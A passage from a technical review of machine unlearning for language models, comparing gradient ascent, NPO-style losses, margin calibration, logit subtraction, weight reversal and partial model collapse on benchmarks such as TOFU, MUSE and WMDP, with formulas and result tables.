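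Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, proposed smoothed gradient ascent (SGA), which pairs every forgotten example with K − 1 "normal" ones. For TOFU, these are the most similar questions in the retain set, or safe replies such as "I don't know" if nothing is similar enough. A smoothing rate r sets the coefficients, where a negative coefficient means forgetting and a positive one means learning:

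forgotten example: −(1 − r(K − 1)/K)

each normal example: −r/K

At r = 0, SGA is plain ascent. With K = 5 and r = −0.4, the coefficient is −1.32 for the forgotten example and 0.08 for each of the four normal ones. At a negative r, SGA is therefore gradient difference with retained data chosen to resemble each forgotten example. A positive r would make the model forget the normal examples as well. The coefficients always add up to −1, so ascent outweighs descent and the objective still has no lower bound.

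On the 1% TOFU task, the best smoothing rate raised forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 for OPT-2.7B, with little change in utility. For Phi-1.5 it rose only from 0.05 to 0.10, a difference of one question out of 40. For Llama-2-7B no setting improved on 0.007. Pang and colleagues derive a formula for the best smoothing rate r, but because the best rate changes during training, they use the formula only to predict whether r should be positive or negative.

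Normalised gradient difference has a firmer mathematical basis. Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, divide the retain gradient g_r and the forget gradient g_f by their lengths before subtracting:

θ ← θ − η(g_r/‖g_r‖ − g_f/‖g_f‖)

To first order, this step cannot raise the retain loss or lower the forget loss. If φ is the angle between the two gradients, the retain loss changes by −η‖g_r‖(1 − cos φ) and the forget loss by η‖g_f‖(1 − cos φ). Plain gradient difference has no such guarantee. If the retain gradient has length 1, the forget gradient has length 100, and cos φ is 0.5, the plain step raises the retain loss by 49η, while the normalised one lowers it by 0.5η.

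A drawback of normalisation is that the step no longer shrinks with the gradients, so the learning rate has to shorten it instead. Jin and colleagues set this rate automatically. Every ten steps, they measure the retain loss a little ahead of and behind the current parameters, fit a parabola, and choose the step size that leads to its lowest point. This step size shrinks as the retain gradient does, so the retained data determine when ascent slows down.

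The table shows word overlap with the correct answers on the 10% TOFU task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain gradient difference weights the two losses equally.

| Model | Forgotten, plain | Retained, plain | Forgotten, normalised | Retained, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
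| Mistral-7B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Most of the gain comes from the normalisation, which raised Phi-1.5's overlap on retained questions from 0.31 to 0.61 with a manually tuned learning rate. The automatic rate then raised the overlap to 0.75. With plain gradient difference, the overlap fell to 0.03 under the automatic rate.

However, a retrained model does not have an overlap near zero on forgotten questions. In experiments by Pang and colleagues and by Garg and colleagues, models that had never seen the forgotten authors still scored 0.41 to 0.43, because they answered in the right format and guessed some of the words.

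### Twenty examples

These results measure what an unlearned model does when nobody has tampered with it. A relearning test fine-tunes the model on a few forgotten examples, then checks whether it can answer questions about the others. If it can, unlearning has probably hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. The test matters most for models whose weights are public, since anyone can fine-tune them.

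Fan and colleagues retrained unlearned models on 20% of the 5% TOFU forget set for three epochs. Forget quality was higher for SimNPO than for NPO and declined more slowly, especially when the relearned examples had the shortest answers. Yin and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20 of the 400 questions in the 10% task. Word overlap on the remaining questions reached 0.46 for SimNPO and 0.35 for NPO. Their SimNPO model had also forgotten less before this fine-tuning, so differences in tuning may explain the disagreement.

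Three of the fourteen methods were based on gradients (including gradient difference), nine were based on preferences (NPO, SimNPO and seven NPO variants), and two trained the model towards a fixed target distribution. After relearning, the mean overlap was 0.41. The seven NPO variants, which add safeguards such as noise or adversarial training, also averaged 0.41, which was worse than plain NPO.

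An overlap of 0.41 is hard to interpret. Models that had never seen the forgotten authors scored about the same in other studies, though those studies used different base models. Fine-tuning on 20 examples might restore the format of an answer, and with it much of the overlap, without restoring any facts. A comparison with a retrained model fine-tuned on the same 20 examples would settle this, but the main results use the original model as the ceiling.

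### The margin that remains

The more distinctive evidence comes from a quantity that Yin and colleagues call the margin:

margin = ln(probability of the correct token) − ln(probability of its strongest rival)

They measured the margin at the point in each answer where the model was most uncertain. In the retrained 1-billion-parameter model, the margin averaged −4.0, so the strongest rival was typically about 55 times as probable as the correct token. After unlearning, the averages ranged from −2.3 to −0.1, with the rival between 10 times and 1.2 times as probable. Across three model sizes, 41 of the 42 results were above the retrained model's margin. The exception was the collapsed gradient difference model.

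This seems to conflict with the finding by Dorna and colleagues that NPO and gradient difference removed more than retraining did, but the two measurements concern different things. A model can lose the ability to write a whole answer while the correct word remains a fairly strong candidate at one uncertain point. Yin and colleagues also found that methods that left larger margins allowed more overlap to return, with rank correlations of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78 at the three model sizes.

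They explain the remaining margin as a balance between two forces. One is the fading push of a saturating loss. For NPO, the push on a token's logit is at most

2(p/p_ref)^β

where p and p_ref are the token's current and original probabilities. The other is the retain loss, which does not fade in the same way. Forgotten and retained answers share a lot of wording (44% of the distinct word pairs in the forget set also occur in the retain set), so pushing a forgotten token down tends to raise the retain loss, whose gradient pushes it back up. The token settles where the two forces balance, which may be well above its level in the retrained model. More training with the same losses would not move that point.

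Ten of the fourteen methods fit this account. NPO, its seven variants and SimNPO all have a weight that fades, as does JensUn, one of the two methods with a fixed target. The other four do not fit. Gradient difference still pushes on improbable tokens at nearly full strength, and Yin and colleagues place two related methods, RMU and PDU, in the same group. UNDIAL, the other method with a fixed target, stops pushing when the model matches the target, not when the token becomes improbable. For these four methods, Yin and colleagues simply assume that the retain loss keeps the correct token's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), above some floor.

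The theorem relies on that floor for every method, and saturation only makes it plausible. The rest of the proof follows because no rival can have a probability above 1 − p, so the margin is never lower than the log-odds. If the unlearned model's log-odds are above the retrained model's margin, its own margin must be too. For example, NPO at 3 billion parameters had average log-odds of −3.8, above the retrained model's margin of −4.2. The same check succeeds in 34 of the 42 cases.

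These checks confirm that the margins are too high, but they don't show that the retain loss is responsible, and some evidence suggests other causes. Gradient difference and UNDIAL ended in the same range as the saturating methods, so saturation cannot be the whole explanation. NPO can also stall without any retain loss, because with β = 1 its weight soon becomes small on long answers. Varying the weight of the retain loss and measuring the final margin would directly test whether the retain loss is responsible.

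### A push towards a reference margin

If fading is the problem, the remedy is a push that lasts until the margin reaches the right level. Yin and colleagues call theirs margin calibration. It is a short extra round of fine-tuning on a model that has already been through unlearning, and it adds the following loss, averaged over the tokens of the forgotten answers:

(1/κ) ln(1 + e^(κ(m − m_ref)))

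where m is the token's current margin, m_ref is its margin in the retrained model, and κ = 5 sets how sharp the transition is. The strength of the push on the margin is σ(κ(m − m_ref)). It is 0.993 when the margin is 1 above the target, 0.5 at the target and 0.007 when it is 1 below. The push therefore depends on the distance from the retrained model and not on how improbable the token has become. The method resembles flooding with a separate level for each token, except that nothing pushes the margin back up if it falls too far. The original unlearning loss stays in place, and a weak penalty limits changes in the model's answers to general instructions.

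With 80 steps of this treatment, the mean overlap after relearning from 20 examples fell from 0.41 to 0.18, and all fourteen methods improved. The table shows the overlap without and with the treatment for different numbers of relearned examples. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the forgotten text.

| Unlearning method | 5 examples | 20 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
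| Gradient difference | 0.36 → 0.02 | 0.43 → 0.16 | 0.43 → 0.22 |
| NPO | 0.31 → 0.13 | 0.35 → 0.25 | 0.36 → 0.31 |
| SimNPO | 0.43 → 0.02 | 0.46 → 0.03 | 0.48 → 0.07 |
| RMU | 0.36 → 0.01 | 0.47 → 0.03 | 0.43 → 0.32 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.27 | 0.38 → 0.28 | 0.37 → 0.30 |

The protection is often temporary. After relearning on 100 examples, the treated NPO model scored close to the untreated one, and the treated RMU model's score rose from 0.03 to 0.32.

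The treatment also reduced utility by more than half, from 0.27 to 0.11 when measured with a single evaluation program. The larger drop in the headline figures, from 0.44 to 0.11, compares results from two different programs. General knowledge declined less. For eleven of the fourteen methods, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within 0.03 of its previous value in the models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, accuracy fell close to chance for three methods.

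In the 1-billion-parameter model, the calibration overshot: the untreated margins had been only 2 to 4 above the retrained model's, but the treated ones ended 31 below it on average. Such improbable answers can reveal what was deleted. The AUC of a loss-based membership inference attack fell from 0.85 to 0.17, but an attacker could get 0.83 by reversing the guesses. Averaged over five such attacks, privacy improved for only six of the fourteen methods. Forget quality was above 0.05 in only two treated models and in none of the untreated ones.

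Low overlap after relearning is not enough to show that a model has forgotten well. Plain ascent, which Yin and colleagues ran for comparison, had an overlap of 0.04 after relearning, but its utility was zero. A badly damaged model has low overlap even after relearning because it can no longer answer much.

A second version of the treatment raises a similar doubt. It uses the original model's margins as the target, so it needs no retrained model. The unlearned model's margins are usually below these already, so the new push is largely inactive. Yet the overlap after relearning was only 0.02 higher than with the full treatment, and utility fell further, to 0.07. Something other than the push must explain at least part of the protection in this version, and general damage to the model is an obvious candidate.

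### "I don't know" after unlearning

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, argue that a model that can no longer give a forgotten answer should say so, and should keep to that position when asked again. They call this honesty, using the term to describe the pattern of answers without implying that a dishonest model intends to deceive. They tested nine unlearning methods with questions about hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark.

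Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", to multiple-choice questions. Models unlearned with ascent or its relatives, including NPO and SimNPO, chose it far more often than the other models did. But when the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California", the models continued to choose it at similar rates. When they then placed the option in a random position, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the weather sentence 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. The models had chosen the fifth option mostly because they were avoiding A to D, not because of its meaning.

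This may be because ascent and NPO had concentrated almost all the probability for the reply's first token on a few tokens, some of them rare or irrelevant, and had sharply lowered the correct answer's probability. On questions without answer options, NPO tended to repeat tokens. RMU left the model more fluent but also more misleading. In one example, the model invented a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart.

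Training a model to refuse does not solve the problem by itself. A model trained with one such method often answered open questions with "I don't know", but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. In another test, Gu and colleagues applied RMU and then refusal training. The model refused 63% of the questions when first asked, but continued to refuse only 26% of the full set after a follow-up question.

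The paper's own method, ReVa, shifts the model's internal activity on forgotten material towards the pattern that accompanies a refusal. When ReVa was applied after RMU, the model initially refused 61% of questions and refused 45% in both rounds. When it was applied after another method, BLUR, the corresponding figures were 64% and 63%. ReVa had little effect on multiple-choice questions, where the model picked "I don't know" only 7% to 9% of the time. The experiments did not include relearning tests, so they don't show whether the refusals would survive fine-tuning.

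This standard also differs from the usual goal of matching a retrained model, which on TOFU typically produces a plausible but made-up answer. An answer of "I don't know" is more useful to someone who needs reliable information, but giving it only for the forgotten authors reveals which ones they were.

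## Ascent compared with retraining, and methods without it, 2024 to 2026

Weighted, bounded and redirected forms of ascent are still designed to raise the loss on the forget set. *Ascent Fails to Forget*, by a team at the Swiss university EPFL, argues that this aim is often wrong, because the forget set and the retain set usually have a lot in common, so a retrained model still does well on much of the forgotten data. Meanwhile, other researchers developed methods that never take an ascent step on the forget set.

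### A hundred models against a hundred

Training is partly random, so two models retrained on the same data make slightly different predictions. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model can't separate that variation from a failure to forget. The EPFL team therefore compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. For each image, they collected every model's margin, which measures how strongly it favours the correct class over the others. Their score, KLoM, is the KL divergence between the two groups' margin distributions, which is zero if they match. They reported the 95th percentile across images, so a good score requires a close match on nearly every image.

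Plain ascent and a version of gradient difference were tested on small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. In each epoch, this version performs ascent on the forget set and then descent on the retain set. Across many settings, most runs either left the model close to the original or damaged it badly.

The exceptions depended on the forget set. For the images with the most influence on the model's predictions, no run showed any sign of unlearning. For random images, some ascent runs moved closer to the retrained models on the forget set but did significant damage elsewhere. For another group of influential images, some runs that combined ascent and descent made progress without breaking the model. These combined runs needed about a quarter of the computation of retraining to forget 100 images, or 0.2% of the data.

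Plain ascent also seemed to work on a set of ten random images, but the team could only identify the successful runs by comparing them with the retrained models. With a small forget set and enough settings to try, some run is likely to come close to the retrained models.

On some data sets, a method that does almost nothing can appear to pass this test. When the team left out 10% of MNIST, the original models scored 1.79 on the forgotten digits and 1.71 on validation digits before any unlearning. Many MNIST digits are near-duplicates, so a model's output for a digit is much the same whether or not it was trained on that digit.

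### The right score on a random forget set

If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, its correct accuracy is known in advance. The retrained model has never seen these examples, so for that model they are simply more test data. For n forgotten examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average can stray from its expected value, gives

P(|test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

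With 1,000 forgotten examples, the probability of a gap of 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.4%. With 100 examples, the upper bound is above 100%, so it is uninformative.

The results of Di and colleagues fit this well. They retrained models without a random tenth of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the models' error on that tenth was within about a third of a percentage point of their test error. Making a model fail on a random forget set therefore makes it less like the retrained model. SCRUB's rewinding step already relied on this idea.

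*Ascent Fails to Forget* goes further and concludes that lowering accuracy on a random forget set inevitably harms test accuracy. The inequality doesn't establish that, because it applies to a model trained without the forget set, whereas an unlearned model has used those examples in both training and unlearning. A network that can memorise wrong labels could in principle get the forgotten images wrong and nearly all others right, though it would still be a poor match for the retrained model.

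Matching the average accuracy isn't enough either, because two models can both get 92% of the forget set right while making their mistakes on different images.

### A step in the wrong direction

The EPFL team also studied a case in which they could calculate the final weights exactly. It is a logistic regression model with the exponential loss, a simpler stand-in for cross-entropy, and a penalty on large weights. Suppose that some examples share a feature that always points to the correct answer, and that this feature has its own weight w. Each of these examples has a loss of e^(−w), so the part of the objective that depends on w is

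s e^(−w) + λw²/2

where s is the share of examples with the feature and λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives we^w = s/λ. The solution is w = W(s/λ), where W is the Lambert function, defined as the inverse of we^w. Gradient difference has the same formula, except that s is the feature's share of the retain set minus its share of the forget set.

The table covers a case with 900 retained and 100 forgotten examples, where 90 of the retained ones have the feature. It shows what happens at λ = 0.01 if 5 or 50 of the forgotten examples also have it.

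| Model | s, 5 forgotten | Weight, 5 forgotten | s, 50 forgotten | Weight, 50 forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.100 | 1.746 | 0.100 | 1.746 |
| Original | 0.095 | 1.713 | 0.140 | 1.964 |
| Gradient difference | 0.050 | 1.327 | −0.400 | falls forever |

In the first case, the feature is rarer in the forget set than in the retain set. Removing the forget set therefore makes the feature slightly more common in the training data, and retraining raises its weight. Gradient difference lowers the weight from the first step and leaves it about 13 times as far from the retrained value as it was in the original model. The same happens whenever one to nine of the forgotten examples contain the feature.

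In the second case, retraining lowers the weight, so ascent starts in the right direction. With a step size of 1, the weight passes the retrained value on the third step, drops below zero on the fifteenth and is below −30 by the nineteenth. The exponential loss exaggerates this final drop because its gradient grows without limit, while the gradient of cross-entropy doesn't. The objective has a minimum only if λ is at least about 1.09, a far stronger penalty than the one used here.

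Early stopping can fix the second case but not the first, where the best number of steps is zero. One forget set can also contain both kinds of feature. If 50 of its examples have one feature and 5 have another, the weight on the first feature needs about three steps and the weight on the other needs none, so no single stopping time suits both.

The first case seems to contradict the undo argument that, at a minimum of the total loss, ascent on the forget set is the same as descent on the retain set. This happens because each model here minimises an average loss plus the same penalty, so removing examples that lack the feature gives the remaining ones more weight against the penalty. With total losses and the same fixed penalty, s would be 0.095 for the original model, 0.090 for the retrained one and 0.085 for gradient difference. Ascent would then move s in the right direction, but too far.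 Average losses with a fixed penalty are common in practice, so the result is relevant, but it depends on this choice and on the overlap between the two sets.

Further training on the retain set does not always repair the damage. In another of the team's examples, a tiny network classifies 14 points at four positions, and the task is to forget two of the four positive points at one position. The best boundary for the remaining 12 points gets 11 right. Under gradient difference, the two forgotten points cancel the two that should stay, so the model trains as if the position were empty and settles on a boundary that gets only 10 of the 12 right. That boundary is a local minimum of the retain loss, so ordinary descent doesn't escape it. A smaller weight on the forget set would solve this example, but the team notes that a similar example exists for any fixed weight.

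### When the model leaves its old minimum

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, asked whether small unlearning steps take a model away from the minimum that training reached. Let w be the model's displacement from that minimum. They assume that the model fits every example perfectly, so each example's gradient is its Hessian, or curvature matrix, times w. Each step is then

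w ← [I − η(1 − α)H_r + ηαH_f] w

where I is the identity matrix, H_r and H_f are the average Hessians in the current retain and forget mini-batches, and α is the weight on forgetting. If the expected squared length of w grows forever, the model leaves the minimum, which they count as successful unlearning.

This can happen without any noise. Suppose α is 0.3, η is 0.1, and in some direction the forget loss has a curvature of 5 and the retain loss a curvature of 1. Each step multiplies the displacement by 1.08, so it grows 47-fold in 50 steps. If both losses have the same curvature, the retain term pulls the model back. That explains why unlearning may be difficult when the two sets depend on the same directions in parameter space.

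The main theorem concerns a different route, through the noise of mini-batches. The model leaves the minimum if

λ_max ≥ √2 σ / (η[(1 − α)n_f √(n_r/B − 1) + αn_r √(n_f/B − 1)])

Here λ_max is the largest curvature of a weighted mixture of the two losses, n_r and n_f are the sizes of the two sets, and B is the mini-batch size. The coherence σ measures how closely the curvature directions of different examples align. High coherence raises the threshold, because similar mini-batches produce less disruptive noise. With 50 examples in each set and η = 1, the threshold is 0.014σ for mini-batches of 10 and 0.009σ for mini-batches of 5. With full batches there is no noise, and the condition can never hold.

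This noise condition would be the same if the model descended on the forget set instead of ascending, because the size of the forget step appears in it only as a square. The condition predicts when a model will leave its minimum but not where it will go, so a collapsed model and one that has forgotten cleanly both meet it.

A second theorem gives a lower threshold, below which the model can return to the minimum. The theorem guarantees this only for some set of curvatures, which a particular network may not have. In simulations with artificial curvatures, the two thresholds closely followed the actual boundary between returning and leaving, especially for mini-batches of at least 10.

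Chang and Khanna derive from this the surprising prediction that memorised data should be easier to forget. A model that memorises noise learns something different from each example, so coherence is low. Their supporting theorem is fairly weak because it compares upper limits on coherence that differ by at most a factor of two. They also tested this on a ResNet-18 by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images and then unlearning 10% of them. After 250 steps, the loss on the forget set averaged 0.18, 0.17 and 1.14 for noise variances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. After 450 steps, it averaged 2.5, 2.9 and 5.6.

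The model did lose its fit to the noisiest images fastest, though the difference between the two lower noise levels was too small to distinguish from variation between runs. However, a loss of 5.6 is much worse than the 2.3 of a model that gives all ten classes equal probability. A high forget loss shows that the model left its minimum, but showing that it forgot properly would require a comparison with retrained models.

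### What gradient difference can recover

Even when gradient difference settles, it may use the available information poorly. In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) study linear models trained with squared error. They assume the user has the original model, the forget set and a random subsample of the retain set, and wants to estimate the parameters that best fit the retained data.

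The table shows how each estimate's error scales, ignoring constant factors. There are p parameters, N training examples, N_r retained examples and n examples in the subsample. The forget set is a fraction f of the data, and δ is the distance between the best parameters for the two sets. The last column uses values from one of the simulations: p = 50, N_r = 20,000, n = 4,000, 1,000 forgotten examples and δ = 2.

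| Estimate | Error scales as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on all retained data | √(p/N_r) | 0.050 |
| Original model | √(p/N) + fδ | 0.144 |
| Trained on the subsample alone | √(p/n) | 0.112 |
| Gradient difference, best weighting | √(p/n) | 0.112 |
| Anchored ascent | √(p/N_r) + fδ√(p/n) | 0.061 |

With the best weighting, gradient difference does no better than training on the subsample without using the original model or the forget set. This is because the formula for its error has an extra term proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight on the retain loss. Raising λ enough to remove that term also makes the ascent part negligible.

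The theorem gives an upper limit on the error, so the actual error could be lower. But in the simulations, with λ chosen by cross-validation, gradient difference was practically indistinguishable from training on the subsample alone. Both results apply to the point where the method converges. A short run that starts from the original model can keep more of what that model learned, but the result depends on when the run stops.

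The last row is the method that Xie and colleagues propose, and it does use ascent. It raises the forget loss while a penalty holds the parameters close to the original model. The strength of the penalty in each direction follows the curvature of the training loss. For squared error, the solution is a single step:

θ_new = θ₀ + H_r⁻¹∇L_f(θ₀)

where θ₀ is the original model, L_f is the total forget loss and H_r is the curvature of the total retain loss, estimated from the subsample. This is the undo argument with the correct step size. With all the retained data, it would give exactly the retrained model.

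Provably, no method with the same information can improve on this error by more than a constant factor, as long as fδ is at most 1. In the simulation, the standard error of one coefficient was 0.0075, compared with 0.0159 for the subsample alone. The correction doesn't require the subsample's correct answers, because curvature under squared error depends only on the inputs.

This is the best theoretical case for ascent, but it applies where retraining is already easy. On a set of Yelp reviews with 1,500 features, the method took 0.25 seconds and retraining took 0.44. A language model has far too many parameters for its curvature matrix to be inverted, and its loss isn't quadratic, so one step would no longer be exact. The result does suggest that plain gradient difference works poorly because it has the ascent term but nothing that ties the model to its starting point.

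### Subtracting a helper's logits

A 2024 method avoids ascent by training a second model to do the opposite of forgetting. Ji, Liu and colleagues, in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, train a helper to remember the forget set and to give every word the same probability on other text. When the main model writes, it uses the logits

unlearned logits = original logits − α × helper logits

For the chicken picture, the original logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog give the chicken a probability of 0.69. If the helper has memorised this picture and has logits of 0, 3 and 0, subtracting half of each from the original logits leaves 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the chicken's probability falls to 0.33. On a picture that the helper has learned nothing about, its logits are all equal, so the subtraction changes every original logit by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

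Training the helper requires only gradient descent on losses that have a minimum, and it reduces the need for retained examples. In ordinary unlearning, a few retained documents have to protect everything else the model knows, whereas the helper only has to avoid learning that knowledge. Ji and colleagues build the helper from the first few layers of the original model, such as 8 out of 32, and train fewer than 20 million added parameters. They include paraphrases of the text to be forgotten so that the helper also recognises the same facts when they are worded differently.

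The table shows their results on TOFU with Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Forget quality, 1% | Forget quality, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 1% | Utility, 5% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.009 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Logit subtraction | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

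Logit subtraction had the best forget quality on all three tasks and no measurable loss of utility. It trained in less than a third of the time the strongest competitor took. But on the 10% task, word overlap with the correct answers on retained questions fell from 98% to 86%. On the same task, overlap on forgotten questions was 43%, close to the retrained model's 40%.

The answers can still be strange. In one example, the model had to forget Isaac Newton. After ten epochs of ascent with a drift penalty, it answered a question about Newton's birth by repeating "Christmas". With logit subtraction, it gave a fluent but equally wrong answer, that Newton was a fictional character.

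Logit subtraction also leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can recover the forgotten answers by running the model without the helper, with no relearning needed. The method therefore suits a model that a company runs on its own servers, not one whose weights are public. The helper must also run alongside the main model for every word, which permanently increases the computation needed to use it.

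### Memorising first, then moving the opposite way

Huang and colleagues apply a similar reversal to the weights. They first train the original model further on the forget set, with a penalty for drift on the retain set. This produces a model that has memorised the unwanted data even more thoroughly. They then start from the original weights and move the opposite way:

θ_forget = θ₀ + α(θ₀ − θ_memorise)

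If memorising raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, an α of 4 puts the new weight at 0.42.

Memorising the forget set and then reversing the weight change is exactly ascent if the memorising takes a single plain gradient step. One descent step of size η moves the weights by −η∇L, and the reversed move is +αη∇L. Over many steps, the two methods differ. Ascent computes a new gradient after each step, as the model fits the forget set less and less well, and these gradients grow. Memorising computes gradients as the fit improves, and they shrink. The user then makes one reversed move of a chosen length. In a direct comparison, the final direction was close to that of NPO and nearly opposite to that of memorising. Repeated ascent steps are therefore unnecessary, but the method still relies on the idea that forgetting is the reverse of learning.

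The setting α also replaces the stopping time, but users can choose it after training, and trying another value takes seconds. The table shows results on MUSE news with Llama-2-7B. A privacy score of zero means a perfect match with the retrained model. A negative score means that forgotten articles still look like training data, and a positive score means that they look less like training data than they do under the retrained model.

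| Model | Word-for-word recall | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 |
| Reversed, α = 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 | −58.8 |
| Reversed, α = 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 | −32.0 |
| Reversed, α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 | −19.8 |
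| Reversed, α = 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 35.8 |

No single value of α matches the retrained model on every measure. At α = 4 the model has lost almost all the material it was meant to forget and kept nearly everything else, which no version of ascent in this comparison achieved, but it has also forgotten far more than a retrained model would. An α between 1 and 2 comes closer to retraining on the first two measures, but the privacy score is then well outside the benchmark's accepted range of −5 to 5.

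On TOFU, the improvement was small. The best version, which averages the reversed model over training, had a forget quality of 0.068, compared with 0.014 for ascent, 0.007 for NPO and 1.0 for retraining. These figures come from the last epoch of each run, so they don't benefit from choosing the best stopping point afterwards. Utility was slightly above the original model's. The paper's convergence proof covers only the memorising phase, so it doesn't guarantee that the model remains usable after the reversed move, which is a large extrapolation at high values of α.

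### Training on the model's own answers

The third alternative involves no reversal. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) uses a known problem with generative models called model collapse. When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, rare answers gradually disappear, because any answer missing from one round's sample is also missing from the next round's training data and may never return. This differs from the catastrophic collapse that ascent causes, although it can also ruin a model.

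Their method, partial model collapse, causes this loss only for the questions to be forgotten. For each question, the current model writes several answers. A scoring rule selects one, favouring those that differ from the original model's answer, and the model trains on it by ordinary gradient descent. An ordinary retain loss protects everything else. The forget set needs only the questions, so the sensitive answers never enter the training data.

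Suppose the model answers "Hedwig" 90% of the time when asked for the name of Harry Potter's owl, and "no idea" the other 10%. It writes five answers, and the rule picks "no idea" if it occurs at least once. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If training reproduces the selected answers exactly, the next model says "no idea" 41% of the time. The next two rounds raise this to 93% and then to more than 99.999%.

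Scholten and colleagues prove that this process converges to answers with the highest possible score, if the original model gives such answers some probability and training makes no errors. In practice, the process could take a very long time to start if an acceptable answer had a probability of one in a million, because it would hardly ever appear among five samples.

Training on a different answer also lowers the old answer's logit differently from ascent. The gradient on that logit equals the old answer's probability p, so it shrinks as p falls, whereas under ascent the gradient has size 1 − p and grows. The model trains on sentences it was already fairly likely to write, which helps keep its writing fluent.

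On all three models tested (Phi-1.5, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-12B), partial model collapse had a better trade-off between removing the answers and keeping utility than ascent, NPO, SimNPO and several other methods. Scholten and colleagues also found that methods that train directly against the forgotten answers distorted the probabilities of the words in those answers, even in unrelated contexts. On multiple-choice questions, an unnaturally low probability could reveal which option was correct.

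Their goal, however, is to keep specific information out of the model's answers, not to match a retrained model. The theory doesn't predict a match either. It predicts that training will end with whichever answers score highest under the scoring rule, while a model that had never read about Hedwig would probably guess a variety of names. The method also requires generating several answers to every forgotten question throughout training, which is slower than computing a loss on a known text.

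### Where ascent remains useful

The case against ascent is strongest when the goal is to match a retrained model. Xie and colleagues distinguish this goal, which matters for privacy and copyright, from correcting a model that has learned from bad data. Removing a backdoor or suppressing a harmful answer is such a correction. The result on random forget sets is not an argument against using ascent for these tasks, because the aim is a high error on the unwanted output.

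Ascent is a simple method for such suppression and takes little computation. It needs only examples of the unwanted output, can run for a few steps, and adds no computation when the model is used later, whereas logit subtraction would need a helper model for as long as the main model was in use. In the backdoor experiments of 2021, a small set of poisoned images was enough to make most attacks fail.

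This advantage has shrunk. Memorising and then reversing the weights takes about as much computation per example as NPO, roughly 43 trillion operations on Llama-2-7B, and the reversal adds almost no computation. The method requires three copies of the weights instead of two, though the third can stay in ordinary memory. A developer who already has the original model and some retained data may therefore have little reason to prefer repeated ascent steps.

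If developers use ascent, the results for linear models favour combining it with something that keeps the model close to its starting point. The drift penalty that Yao and colleagues added in 2023 does this roughly, but it lacks the exact curvature that makes the linear version optimal, so the weights on the different terms still need tuning. When the goal is suppression, developers can tune these weights without a retrained model by checking how often the unwanted output still appears and how well the model does everything else.

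## Negative examples in preference and reinforcement training, 2019 to 2026

Developers also lower the probability of specific text to improve a model's answers rather than to make it forget. The text is an example of what to avoid, such as a repeated phrase, the worse of two replies or a wrong solution to a maths problem. The update is much the same as in machine unlearning, and so is the risk of collapse. But the replacement for the unwanted answer matters more here, because the aim is a better answer.

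### Unlikelihood training

Language models of the late 2010s often repeated themselves. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, measured this in a model that always picked the most probable next token. On average, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their remedy adds a second loss to ordinary cross-entropy. For a token that should not come next, the loss is

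−ln(1 − p)

where p is the token's probability. In the simplest version, the unwanted tokens are all those that have already occurred in the text, except the one that really comes next.

Plain ascent would minimise ln p instead. Minimising either loss lowers the token's logit, but the gradient with respect to that logit is 1 − p for ascent and p for unlikelihood. (The derivative of p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which the logarithm divides by p for ascent and by 1 − p for unlikelihood.) At a probability of 0.9, the gradient is 0.1 for ascent and 0.9 for unlikelihood. At 0.01, it is 0.99 for ascent and 0.01 for unlikelihood. Unlikelihood therefore saturates as p approaches zero, and its loss can't fall below zero.

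In the one-logit example, unlikelihood takes about 5 steps to bring the logit from 4 to 0, and then about 22,000 more to reach −10. Ascent takes 58 steps to reach 0 and 11 more to reach −10. With only two possible answers, unlikelihood on one is identical to ordinary descent on the other, so it slows down in the same way. It also avoids the long initial period when ascent barely changes a confident answer.

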